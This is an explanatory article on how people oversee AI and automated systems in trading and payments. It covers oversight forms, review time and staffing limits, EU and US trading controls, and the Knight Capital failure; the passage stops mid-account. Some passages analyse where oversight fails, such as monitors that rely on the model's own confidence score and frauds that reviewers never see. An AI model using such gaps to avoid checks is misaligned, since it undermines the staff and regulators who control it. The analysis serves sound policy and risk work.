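# Human oversight of AI in real-time trading and payments

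## What does human oversight mean when AI makes fast financial decisions?

Human oversight of AI in trading and payments is how people approve, watch, limit, stop and correct AI systems that buy and sell securities or move money between accounts. Banks, trading firms and payment companies have used such systems for years. Most are machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data and use them to predict something narrow, such as where a price will go in the next second or how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. More recently, firms have added generative AI, which writes text and code, and AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

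These systems make very large numbers of decisions, each in a fraction of a second, so a person can rarely review one before it takes effect. Regulators still ask for human oversight, a term that covers arrangements as different as a trader approving an order and a committee meeting four times a year to set loss limits.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone does not make oversight effective.

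### How a share order reaches the market

Suppose a pension fund is considering buying 50,000 shares in a company. A model may have forecast the share's volatility (how much its price tends to swing) or scored the tone of news about the company. A portfolio manager reads the output and decides to buy, perhaps after days of thought.

Software handles most of the remaining steps. Buying 50,000 shares in a single order could push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits the order into perhaps several hundred small ones and spreads them over the day, speeding up or slowing down as prices move. For each small order, a second program, the router, picks a trading venue by comparing prices, fees and the chance of finding a seller. Before the order leaves the firm, it must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks such as limits on price or size. These checks are usually fixed rules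 that don't use machine learning. The exchange's software then matches the order with a seller's, which completes the trade. Money and shares change hands a day or two later, and surveillance software checks the records for errors and signs of manipulation.

AI can act at most of these steps. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists volatility forecasting, sentiment analysis, algorithmic and high-frequency trading, and market surveillance among current uses. People can act at fewer steps. The portfolio manager is involved at the start, a trader can watch the algorithm work, risk staff set the limits in the pre-trade controls, and an analyst reads the surveillance alerts afterwards. No one can intervene between the router and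 the exchange. At a high-frequency trading firm, no portfolio manager is involved at the start either, because the forecast triggers the order directly. Such firms compete on latency, the time between an event and the system's response to it.

### How a payment reaches the payee

A customer might use a banking app to send a builder £400 as an instant payment. The customer enters the builder's account details and the amount, then confirms with a fingerprint. The bank's systems check the customer's identity and balance, and in some countries they compare the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account. A fraud model then scores the payment based on factors such as whether the customer has paid this account before and whether the phone is familiar. Other software screens the names against sanctions lists.

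The bank then acts on the score according to thresholds it has chosen. It sends the payment if the score is low and refuses it if the score is very high. If the score falls in between, the model may defer, meaning it passes the case to a person, and the bank puts a hold on the payment, delaying it while someone checks it. If the payment goes out, the payment system carries the instruction to the builder's bank, which runs its own checks and credits the account. Without a hold, the whole process takes seconds, and the money is hard to get back afterwards.

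When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends an authorisation request to the customer's bank, and the bank's model scores the purchase while the customer waits. The money usually reaches the shop's account a day or more later, which gives the firms involved some time to make corrections, though the customer has already left with the goods.

### Six forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) names six common forms of oversight in its June 2026 draft. The final version came out in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists human oversight as the tenth of its 12 voluntary practices.

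With a *human in the loop*, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The FSB thinks this may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person steps in periodically or when necessary. For example, a chatbot answers routine questions, and staff take over when it detects that a customer is frustrated. A *human in command* (in practice often a committee) decides how much autonomy the system gets, sets its guardrails and manages its overall impact, but doesn't see individual decisions. The FSB associates this role with highly autonomous systems, such as agents.

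*AI in the loop* means that AI helps people oversee, for example by raising alerts for them to answer. The FSB expects that firms may need it as they run more AI systems. The remaining two entries are mechanisms. A *kill switch* lets people halt a system or gradually restrict it. *Contestability* lets an affected person, such as a customer who suspects they were refused a loan because of bias, appeal and obtain redress.

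Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected that the list lacks a criterion for whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In the FSB's own example of human-on-the-loop oversight, a person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score, which the AI itself produces. The objection is especially strong for payments, because staff who see only the cases the model is unsure about will never review a fraud that it classifies with high confidence as an honest payment.

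### Approving a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in decisions, which the spatial metaphors "in" and "on" blur. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override one, or alter the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

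Requiring a person's approval differs from giving them a veto in what happens when they do nothing. An order that needs a trader's approval is not sent if the trader is away from the desk, whereas an order that the trader has ten seconds to veto goes out anyway. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between these two arrangements, although an older scale of automation levels places them side by side, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

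A gate isn't necessarily the stronger safeguard. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. A trader who watches an algorithm all day without intervening has not affected any order, but Baum and Laux still count such watching as a large part of effective oversight, provided the trader would have stopped a bad order.

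The meaning of human oversight also depends on which decision is being overseen. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. Similarly, the pension fund's portfolio manager must approve the purchase of 50,000 shares but has no part in any of the several hundred small orders that make it up. The customer must approve the payment with a fingerprint before any money moves, but the bank's software usually decides alone whether to release, refuse or hold it. A firm can therefore accurately describe the same transaction as human-approved or as fully automated, so saying that there is a human in the loop means little unless the firm specifies which decision the human makes.

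A payment process that releases most payments automatically and holds a few fits neither definition as a whole, because only some payments need a person to release them. It helps to treat the held payments as a separate process. The analyst is a gate if those payments stay on hold until the analyst releases them, but has only a veto if the bank's system sends them anyway when the time runs out.

In its list the FSB ties only the kill switch to trading, and none of the six forms to payments. Its definitions carry over to both paths without much strain, though:

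| Form of oversight | Share order | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A portfolio manager approves the whole order before the algorithm starts | An analyst releases or refuses a payment on hold |
| AI in the loop | Surveillance software flags an odd pattern, and an analyst investigates | A fraud model raises an alert, and an analyst examines the account |
| Human on the loop | A trader watches the algorithm and can pause or adjust it | Fraud staff watch the flow of payments and can block a payee |
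| Human in command | Managers decide which strategies may run, and within what price and size limits | Managers decide which payments software may release alone, and at what scores |
| Kill switch | Staff cancel all open orders and block new ones | Staff suspend a payment channel or take a model out of use |
| Contestability | A trading firm asks the exchange to review a trade at a plainly wrong price | A customer disputes a refusal, or claims back money lost to fraud |

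AI in the loop is a gate if the payment or order waits for the analyst, and a switch if it doesn't. It may also make the analyst's judgment less independent. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their view separately from the machine and people whose view partly consists of what the machine has shown them. An analyst who opens a case because of a fraud score, and sees the score first, may drift towards the second group. This matters because, as Faas and colleagues point out, a person needs some capacity for judgment that doesn't depend on the system in order to assess it.

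### Before, during and after

People can also oversee the same system at different times. Baum and Laux call oversight *synchronous* when a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once, and *asynchronous* when a person reviews logs or audits later. The difference is whether the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. For example, a bank that holds a day's payments until someone has reviewed them has synchronous oversight, even though the process is slow. If the bank instead reviews instant payments the next morning, its oversight is asynchronous because the money has already gone, but it can still use the review to adjust the model or its thresholds and improve later decisions.

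In their third mode, *anticipatory* oversight, people set limits on what the system may do before it acts. Nobody can intervene while the emergency brake is braking, for example, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Pre-trade controls and fraud thresholds are examples of this mode, as is most of what a human in command does. Baum and Laux count setting limits as oversight only if people can later review how the system behaved and revise those limits. They consider a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life to be ordinary design.

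A firm usually needs different people for these jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three groups: real-time overseers, who can halt or override a single output; developers, who monitor overall performance and retrain a model when its accuracy drifts; and compliance officers, who enforce rules and contracts. In a bank, the first group might be the fraud analysts on shift and the second the team that maintains the fraud model. Contestability doesn't fit neatly into this division because it starts after the event but, unlike an audit, can correct a single outcome, as when a bank refunds a customer.

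Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain workable where autonomous systems act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to react. They argue this from the structure of the three modes and offer no measurements. Some in the industry hold a similar view. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports the survey's finding that "traditional manual oversight" does not suit AI in financial services.

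### How much financial firms automate

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI. The questions about agents were in the full survey, which 105 firms completed.

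Of those 105 firms, 80% use agents to support decisions, 46% have agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions. Firms could report more than one kind. Only 2% have agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement in real time. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments.

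Forecasting and execution models have long placed orders without human approval. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Yet the FSB counts algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI. The firms probably mean agents and language models, while the FSB includes the older forecasting and execution models.

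The previous survey, from 2024, covered all kinds of AI and counted use cases. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of the use cases at 118 firms involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, with people involved in critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. This figure isn't comparable with the 2% for 2026, which is a share of firms and covers only agents. Neither figure measures how many decisions go through without a person. A fraud model that scores every payment a bank sends counts as one use case, the same as a tool that summarises contracts for the legal department.

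The 2026 answers about governance may matter more for fast decisions, because much of the oversight has to happen before and after the decision itself. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material. 凤凰网 reports that 24% of firms say they understand such third-party systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances.

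## Why can a person not approve every trade or payment?

Having a person approve every order and payment could stop bad ones before they took effect, but it is impractical. Many decisions are needed faster than a person can make them, and there are too many for any affordable number of staff. Bad orders and payments are also so rare that a reviewer would spend nearly all day looking at good ones.

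### Time

Before approving an order or a payment, a person has to notice it, understand it, decide and act. These steps happen one after another, as *A Comparative Study on Visual Choice Reaction Time for Different Colors* describes for even simple reactions, so the time they take adds up. A person can approve a decision only if:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ time left before the decision takes effect*

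A reviewer has less time than the official deadline allows, because computers and networks use up part of that time and the case may wait in a queue before anyone opens it.

People can react only so quickly. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after subtracting screen and mouse delays. Just detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds. The participants knew what to look for and had only one possible response, so they had almost nothing to understand or decide.

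A person needs time to understand a trade or payment before approving it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. It adds that in many activities, the fastest anyone can notice such a cue and physically react is about one second. A reviewer who has to read something needs far longer. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pools 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a reviewer can read about 40 words in ten seconds, with no time left to think about them.

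Some trading decisions must be made in far less time than a person takes to react. If the price of a share-index future jumps in Chicago, the prices that traders have posted elsewhere for related shares become out of date. Fast firms race to trade at the old prices, while the traders who posted them race to cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts, so they show who lost each race. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and the races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average person in the button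 experiment took more than 20,000 times as long to respond.

Newer data from Chicago show how quickly market information changes. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) followed the price feed for one futures contract on the exchange CME for more than a year. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond, and in busy moments it sent out data packets about 7.5 microseconds apart. At that rate, about 28,000 packets would arrive in the time a person takes to press a button. Maciejewski's software typically took about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell.

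An order needs to go out before the information behind it is out of date, although no rule requires that to happen within microseconds. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) lists this problem, which it calls staleness, among the main reasons for wanting low latency. A trader could spend ten seconds approving an order, but by then the price that justified it might be gone. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) reports a study of one German share in which a 1% increase in latency was associated with a 0.9% higher likelihood of an unwanted change in the order book. This suggests that even small delays matter to a fast strategy, although the ratio can't be extended to human delays, which are many thousands of per cent longer. Slower strategies, such as the pension fund's, have more time, whereas a firm that posts prices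 may have microseconds to withdraw one.

Speed also limits people who only want to step in when something goes wrong. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, a 2013 paper by Johnson and colleagues, reports 18,520 sudden swings in share prices from 2006 to 2011. In each, the price moved by more than 0.8% and ticked at least ten times in the same direction within 1.5 seconds. The sizes of swings that lasted over a second followed a regular statistical pattern, which broke down once the researchers included shorter ones. They took this as a sign that machines alone set prices on timescales below about a second.

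Later research disputes the cause. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that in at least 60% of such swings, most of the price change came from a single market order (an order to trade at once at whatever price is available), so those swings don't require machines to react to one another. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 across 100 heavily traded US shares. But 444 of the 2021 swings hit American Airlines on a single day in January, when traders who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back, so the counts don't show a steady rise. Henrichs and colleagues think that brief shortages of standing orders explain many of the swings, regardless of who is trading.

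Most of these swings ended before a person could have judged whether to intervene, which matters more for oversight than what caused them. Henrichs and colleagues chose the 1.5-second limit themselves, so the swings they found were bound to be short. But when they extended the limit to two seconds, the count rose by only 11% for 2014 and 7% for 2021.

The deadline for approving a card payment depends on how long a customer will stand at the till, which is probably several seconds. A bank employee could press a button in that time but could not phone the cardholder or read through the account's history. Software works much faster than this deadline requires. According to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, the company's system evaluates more than 500 attributes of a transaction in about a millisecond. Mastercard (2024) reports that a newer model takes under 50 milliseconds to improve its fraud score.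 PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa 'Step In' (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes a stand-in system that answers in milliseconds when a bank's own system is down and can apply limits chosen in advance, such as $500 for a particular group of cards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payee's bank to make an instant euro payment available, and confirm that it has done so, within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state, so a reviewer at the payee's bank who runs out of time stops the payment even if it is legitimate. Banks in the euro area have had to accept incoming instant payments since January 2025 and offer outgoing ones since October 2025. Banks in EU countries that don't use the euro follow in 2027.

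The regulation also addresses a human check that could not be completed within ten seconds. Banks commonly compared the names on each transfer with lists of people and organisations whose assets the EU has frozen. According to the regulation's preamble, this practice flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which involved nobody on the lists. Banks could not investigate flagged instant payments in time, so they rejected them. Lawmakers kept the deadline but now require banks to compare their customers with the lists at least once a day, and bar them from repeating this comparison during an instant payment. Staff can still investigate whether a possible match is a customer on a list, but they do so without holding up a payment. Banks can still check for money laundering and other kinds of sanctions during the payment.

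### Volume

Even with no deadline, someone has to do the reviewing. The average number of reviewers at work at any moment is:

*reviewers busy = payments per second × share flagged × seconds per review*

If one case arrives every second and each takes 300 seconds to review, 300 cases are open at once, and each needs its own reviewer.

An imaginary bank handles 100 payments a second, and a person takes five minutes to review each one. Reviewing every payment would keep 30,000 people busy (100 × 300 seconds). The bank could instead review only the payments its model flags. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. Each second, it would flag an average of 0.08 frauds (0.1 × 80%) and 0.999 honest payments (99.9 × 1%). Reviewing these 1.079 alerts a second would still keep about 324 people busy (1.079 × 300), and only 7.4%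 of the alerts would be real frauds (0.08 ÷ 1.079).

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption | Reviews started per second | Reviewers busy | Share of reviewed payments that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.079 | 324 | 7.4% |
| Fraud is ten times rarer | 1.008 | 302 | 0.8% |
| The model flags only 0.1% of honest payments | 0.180 | 54 | 44% |
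| A review takes ten seconds | 1.079 | 11 | 7.4% |
| Staff review every payment | 100 | 30,000 | 0.1% |

If fraud were ten times rarer, reviewers would have almost as much work, because almost all the alerts come from honest payments. Reducing false positives helps much more, so the bank might do better to improve its model than to hire reviewers. Ten-second reviews seem to reduce the work most, but reviewers would again have time to read only 40 words.

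The bank would have to employ more than 324 people, because payments arrive at all hours. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 324 seats would require about 1,360 staff, before allowing for holidays, breaks and training.

The formula also gives only an average, and cases tend to arrive in bunches. Maciejewski found this in the Chicago price feed, where each transaction makes others more likely soon afterwards. In a simulation, software that needed 32 microseconds per packet had ample capacity for the average flow, yet the slowest 1% of packets took at least four to five times that long to get through. Delays would have been small if the same number of packets had arrived independently. Payments may bunch as well, for instance on paydays or when a gang attacks many customers at once. A bank then needs spare reviewers, or it has to let cases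 wait, which leaves less time for each decision.

Real volumes are much larger than those in the example. Mastercard's system scores 143 billion transactions a year, or about 4,500 a second. Reviewing each one for five minutes would keep about 1.4 million people busy at any moment. Many banks would share that work, but the total would be the same. Visa (2024) gives a higher scoring rate of 65,000 transactions a second.

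*The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days for the shares of 350 companies on a single London exchange. That is about 51 million messages a day, or 1,700 for every second of an eight-and-a-half-hour session. Many of these are cancellations or replies from the exchange. But if only one in ten were an order needing approval, and each approval took ten seconds, about 1,700 people would be busy approving orders throughout the session.

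### Rarity

In the bank example, a reviewer checks 12 alerts an hour and sees a real fraud about once every 68 minutes. Someone who released every flagged payment without reading it would be right 92.6% of the time. The bank therefore can't use overall accuracy to tell whether a reviewer is paying attention, and has to count the frauds the reviewer catches and misses. If staff reviewed all payments instead of only the flagged ones, the same reviewer would see a fraud about once every 83 hours of work, or roughly once a fortnight.

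Reviewers also have a harder task than the model did, because the model has already used the most obvious evidence. Before an alert, the odds that a payment is fraudulent are 1 to 999. The model flags 80% of frauds and 1% of honest payments, so an alert multiplies the odds by 80, to about 1 to 12.5. To be 90% sure of fraud (odds of 9 to 1), the reviewer needs more evidence that is about 112 times as common among flagged frauds as among flagged honest payments.

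The reviewer is unlikely to find the evidence needed to judge a flagged payment in the data the model used, because details such as a new payee or an unfamiliar phone are already part of the fraud score. The honest payments the model flags are those that most resemble fraud, such as a customer's first large transfer to a builder, sent from a phone they bought last week. To tell them apart from real fraud, the reviewer usually has to learn something new, perhaps by asking the customer about who suggested the payment and why. Such questions take minutes, so rare errors make the time problem worse.

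However, an alert's usefulness depends on what the reviewer can do with it. A bank does not need to be 90% sure of fraud to make a phone call, and a 7.4% chance may well justify a short hold on a large payment, even if it wouldn't justify refusing it.

After a long run of false positives, reviewers have good reason to expect the next alert to be false too. They may get little chance to correct that expectation, because they may not learn that they released a fraudulent payment until weeks later, if at all. Measuring how often reviewers miss real errors under these conditions requires experiments. Whatever that rate is, reviewers never see the frauds the model misses, which come to 72 an hour in the example.

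The same calculation applies to trading firms. Suppose one order in 100,000 is faulty, and an automatic check stops all the faulty orders along with 0.1% of the sound ones. Only about 1% of the stopped orders will be faulty, so a trader who has to release each one will nearly always be approving a sound order.

### Could the deadlines be longer?

These deadlines come largely from rules and competition, so people could choose to loosen them. The EU set its ten-second limit by law, for example, and could have chosen ten minutes. In trading, physics does set a minimum time for signals to travel between markets, but it doesn't require anyone to trade that fast. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) notes that light would need just under 4 milliseconds to cover the 730 miles between the markets of Chicago and those around New York.

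*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim, traces the race for speed to a basic flaw in the design of financial markets. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, as they arrive, so even when all traders see the same news at once, the one whose order arrives first takes the profit. Exchanges could instead collect orders and match them together in frequent auctions, which would make a lead of a few microseconds nearly worthless.

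Whether that would harm investors depends on how much they benefit from speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that algorithmic trading made prices more informative and narrowed the spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move to electronic markets has on the whole reduced the cost of trading, but they add that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. This suggests that investors have gained a lot from automation but little from the latest increases in speed. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a study in which market depth, the amount people can trade at or near the current price, fell when Nasdaq cut its latency from microseconds to nanoseconds.

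The races also cost investors money. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the average race is worth about £2, and that together the races add about £41,900 to the cost of every £1 billion traded. They also estimate that a market design without races would lower investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

A single firm can't get this gain by slowing down on its own. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others. In a model that Aquilina and colleagues analyse, a slow firm that posts prices loses every time a race starts. A firm that made its traders approve each price change would be in this position, and would have to absorb the losses or offer its customers worse prices. An exchange or a regulator could slow everyone at once, but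 *Liquid Speed* relays a warning that exchanges may design such delays to maximise their own profits. *When Finance Meets Physics* expresses doubt that society gains from saving another microsecond, but leaves open whether slowing the race would have serious unintended consequences.

Ending the race to trade microseconds faster would not give people time to approve orders, either. Holding an auction every second would remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster, but a second is still too short for a person to consider an order. If approval took minutes, traders who post prices would be unable to update them as news arrived, and they would probably widen their spreads to cover that risk. Investors would then pay more to trade, even if they never wanted a person to check their orders.

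In payments, speed mainly benefits the people waiting for money. EUbusiness's *Euro money transfers to arrive 'within ten seconds'* (2024) describes the EU rule as intended to spare consumers and businesses, especially small ones, that wait. Slowing every payment would inconvenience all of them a little. A builder, for example, might not start work until the £400 arrives. The benefit would go to a much smaller group, the people who would otherwise lose a great deal to fraud. In the bank example, delaying every payment would hold up 999 honest ones for each fraudulent one, while delaying only the flagged payments would hold up 12 or 13 honest ones for each fraud flagged, which is much easier to defend.

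But a longer deadline wouldn't reduce the number of reviewers the bank needs. If the law gave the bank a whole day to complete each payment, reviewing them all would still take 30,000 people, and 99.9% of the payments they reviewed would be legitimate.

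## How is automated trading supervised if nobody approves the orders?

People supervise automated trading mostly before and after the trades happen. They test and approve the software, set limits that other software applies to every order, and review the records later. While the market is open, staff watch for trouble and can shut an algorithm down, and exchanges can halt trading. Regulators designed these controls for ordinary algorithms, and firms that add AI to their trading systems have to apply the same controls to it.

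In the European Union, the main rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in a technical standard called RTS 6. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces it. The text is in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017). The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted Rule 15c3-5, or the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange.

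A firm can't avoid these rules by having a trader approve each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer has set an order's price, size or timing, even when a trader has to authorise the order. This definition appears in its non-binding guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) similarly allows a broker to rely on manual checks only if the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If an electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks must be automatic too. Both regulators therefore treat human approval as an addition to automatic controls, not a replacement.

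### Approving the algorithm

Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must first test the algorithm on systems separate from its trading systems. The tests must check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works when markets are under stress. The firm also records who made each material change, who approved it and when.

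The firm then releases the algorithm with preset limits on the number of securities it trades, the size and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), the EU's original text, calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

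Approving the algorithm before its release, rather than each order, gives people time to decide. A manager can spend a week deciding whether to release an algorithm that will later place an order every few microseconds. But that one approval may cover millions of orders, so a mistake in it does much more harm than a mistake about any single order.

Machine learning makes it harder to say when a new approval is due. ESMA says a firm should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a model. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A model that keeps learning while it trades is the hardest case, because it has no obvious new version to approve.

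British firms seem to be better at releasing algorithms carefully than at testing them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The firms released algorithms slowly, in phases, and good practice included starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. But some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked and relied mainly on surveillance after trading to detect possible market manipulation. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the product.

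### Limits on every order

RTS 6 requires several pre-trade controls. A price collar blocks orders priced outside a set range. Other controls cap an order's value, the number of shares in it, and the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. A throttle disables a strategy after it has executed a preset number of times, and the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The firm must also block orders that would breach its own risk limits, and must count every order toward its pre-trade limits as soon as it is sent.

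The US rule has similar core requirements. A broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A hedge fund that trades through a broker therefore can't loosen the broker's limits on the fund's orders.

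Neither set of rules specifies how high the limits should be. SEC staff leave the dollar figure to the broker's reasonable business judgment, but the broker must be able to explain it. ESMA expects European firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to involve risk and compliance staff as well as traders. It matters who sets and checks the limit, because a firm could meet the formal requirement with one too loose to prevent a serious loss. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms in its review, but at some of them it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked.

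ESMA found more variation. In 2024 it and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU, following a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier that a Citigroup trader's mistaken order had set off. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices often diverged and were not always robust. ESMA's 2026 guidance responds by separating hard blocks from soft ones:

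- A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it or get round it by cutting the order into smaller pieces.
- A soft block has a lower threshold and works as a warning. ESMA recommends that a trader should have to do something active to dismiss it, such as typing the order's details again.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that a control has blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. Under this procedure, a person approves individual orders only after software has stopped them.

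Limits on single orders can't catch every fault. Suppose the pension fund's algorithm splits its purchase of 50,000 shares into 250 orders of 200 shares each, and the firm caps each order at 1,000 shares. If a bug makes the algorithm keep buying after it has bought all 50,000, every extra order is still under the cap. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well, and to check the running total of the small orders against it.

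### Watching the market and stopping

Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor orders in real time while the firm is sending them. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, and an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader.

Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets the same limit for trading venues. The US rule requires brokers to make sure surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately, but it sets no limit in seconds.

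The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Staff must then respond "as soon as possible", and the European Commission's text allows for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. Even the alert may come too late for very fast events. The sudden price swings that Johnson and colleagues counted were over within 1.5 seconds, so an alert could meet the legal deadline but arrive 3.5 seconds after the swing ended. Live monitoring is more useful against faults that continue, such as an algorithm stuck in a loop.

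For those cases, RTS 6 requires the firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can switch off one without switching off everything. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does. ESMA expects a firm that has outsourced an algorithm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

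After a firm uses a kill switch, it still owns whatever the algorithm has bought, and may have lost the orders meant to offset the risk of holding it. Other traders can suffer too, if the firm was one of the few offering to buy or sell a particular share. RTS 6 therefore requires a policy on when to use the switch, other ways to manage the remaining positions, and the ability to shut down without causing disorder. Staff are likely to hesitate if they have to weigh all this for the first time during an emergency.

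### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty software release in the summer of 2012 led to losses of more than $460 million in a single morning. The software was ordinary code with no AI in it.

The fault was in a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

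On 27 July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, ahead of a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, which kept the old code. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

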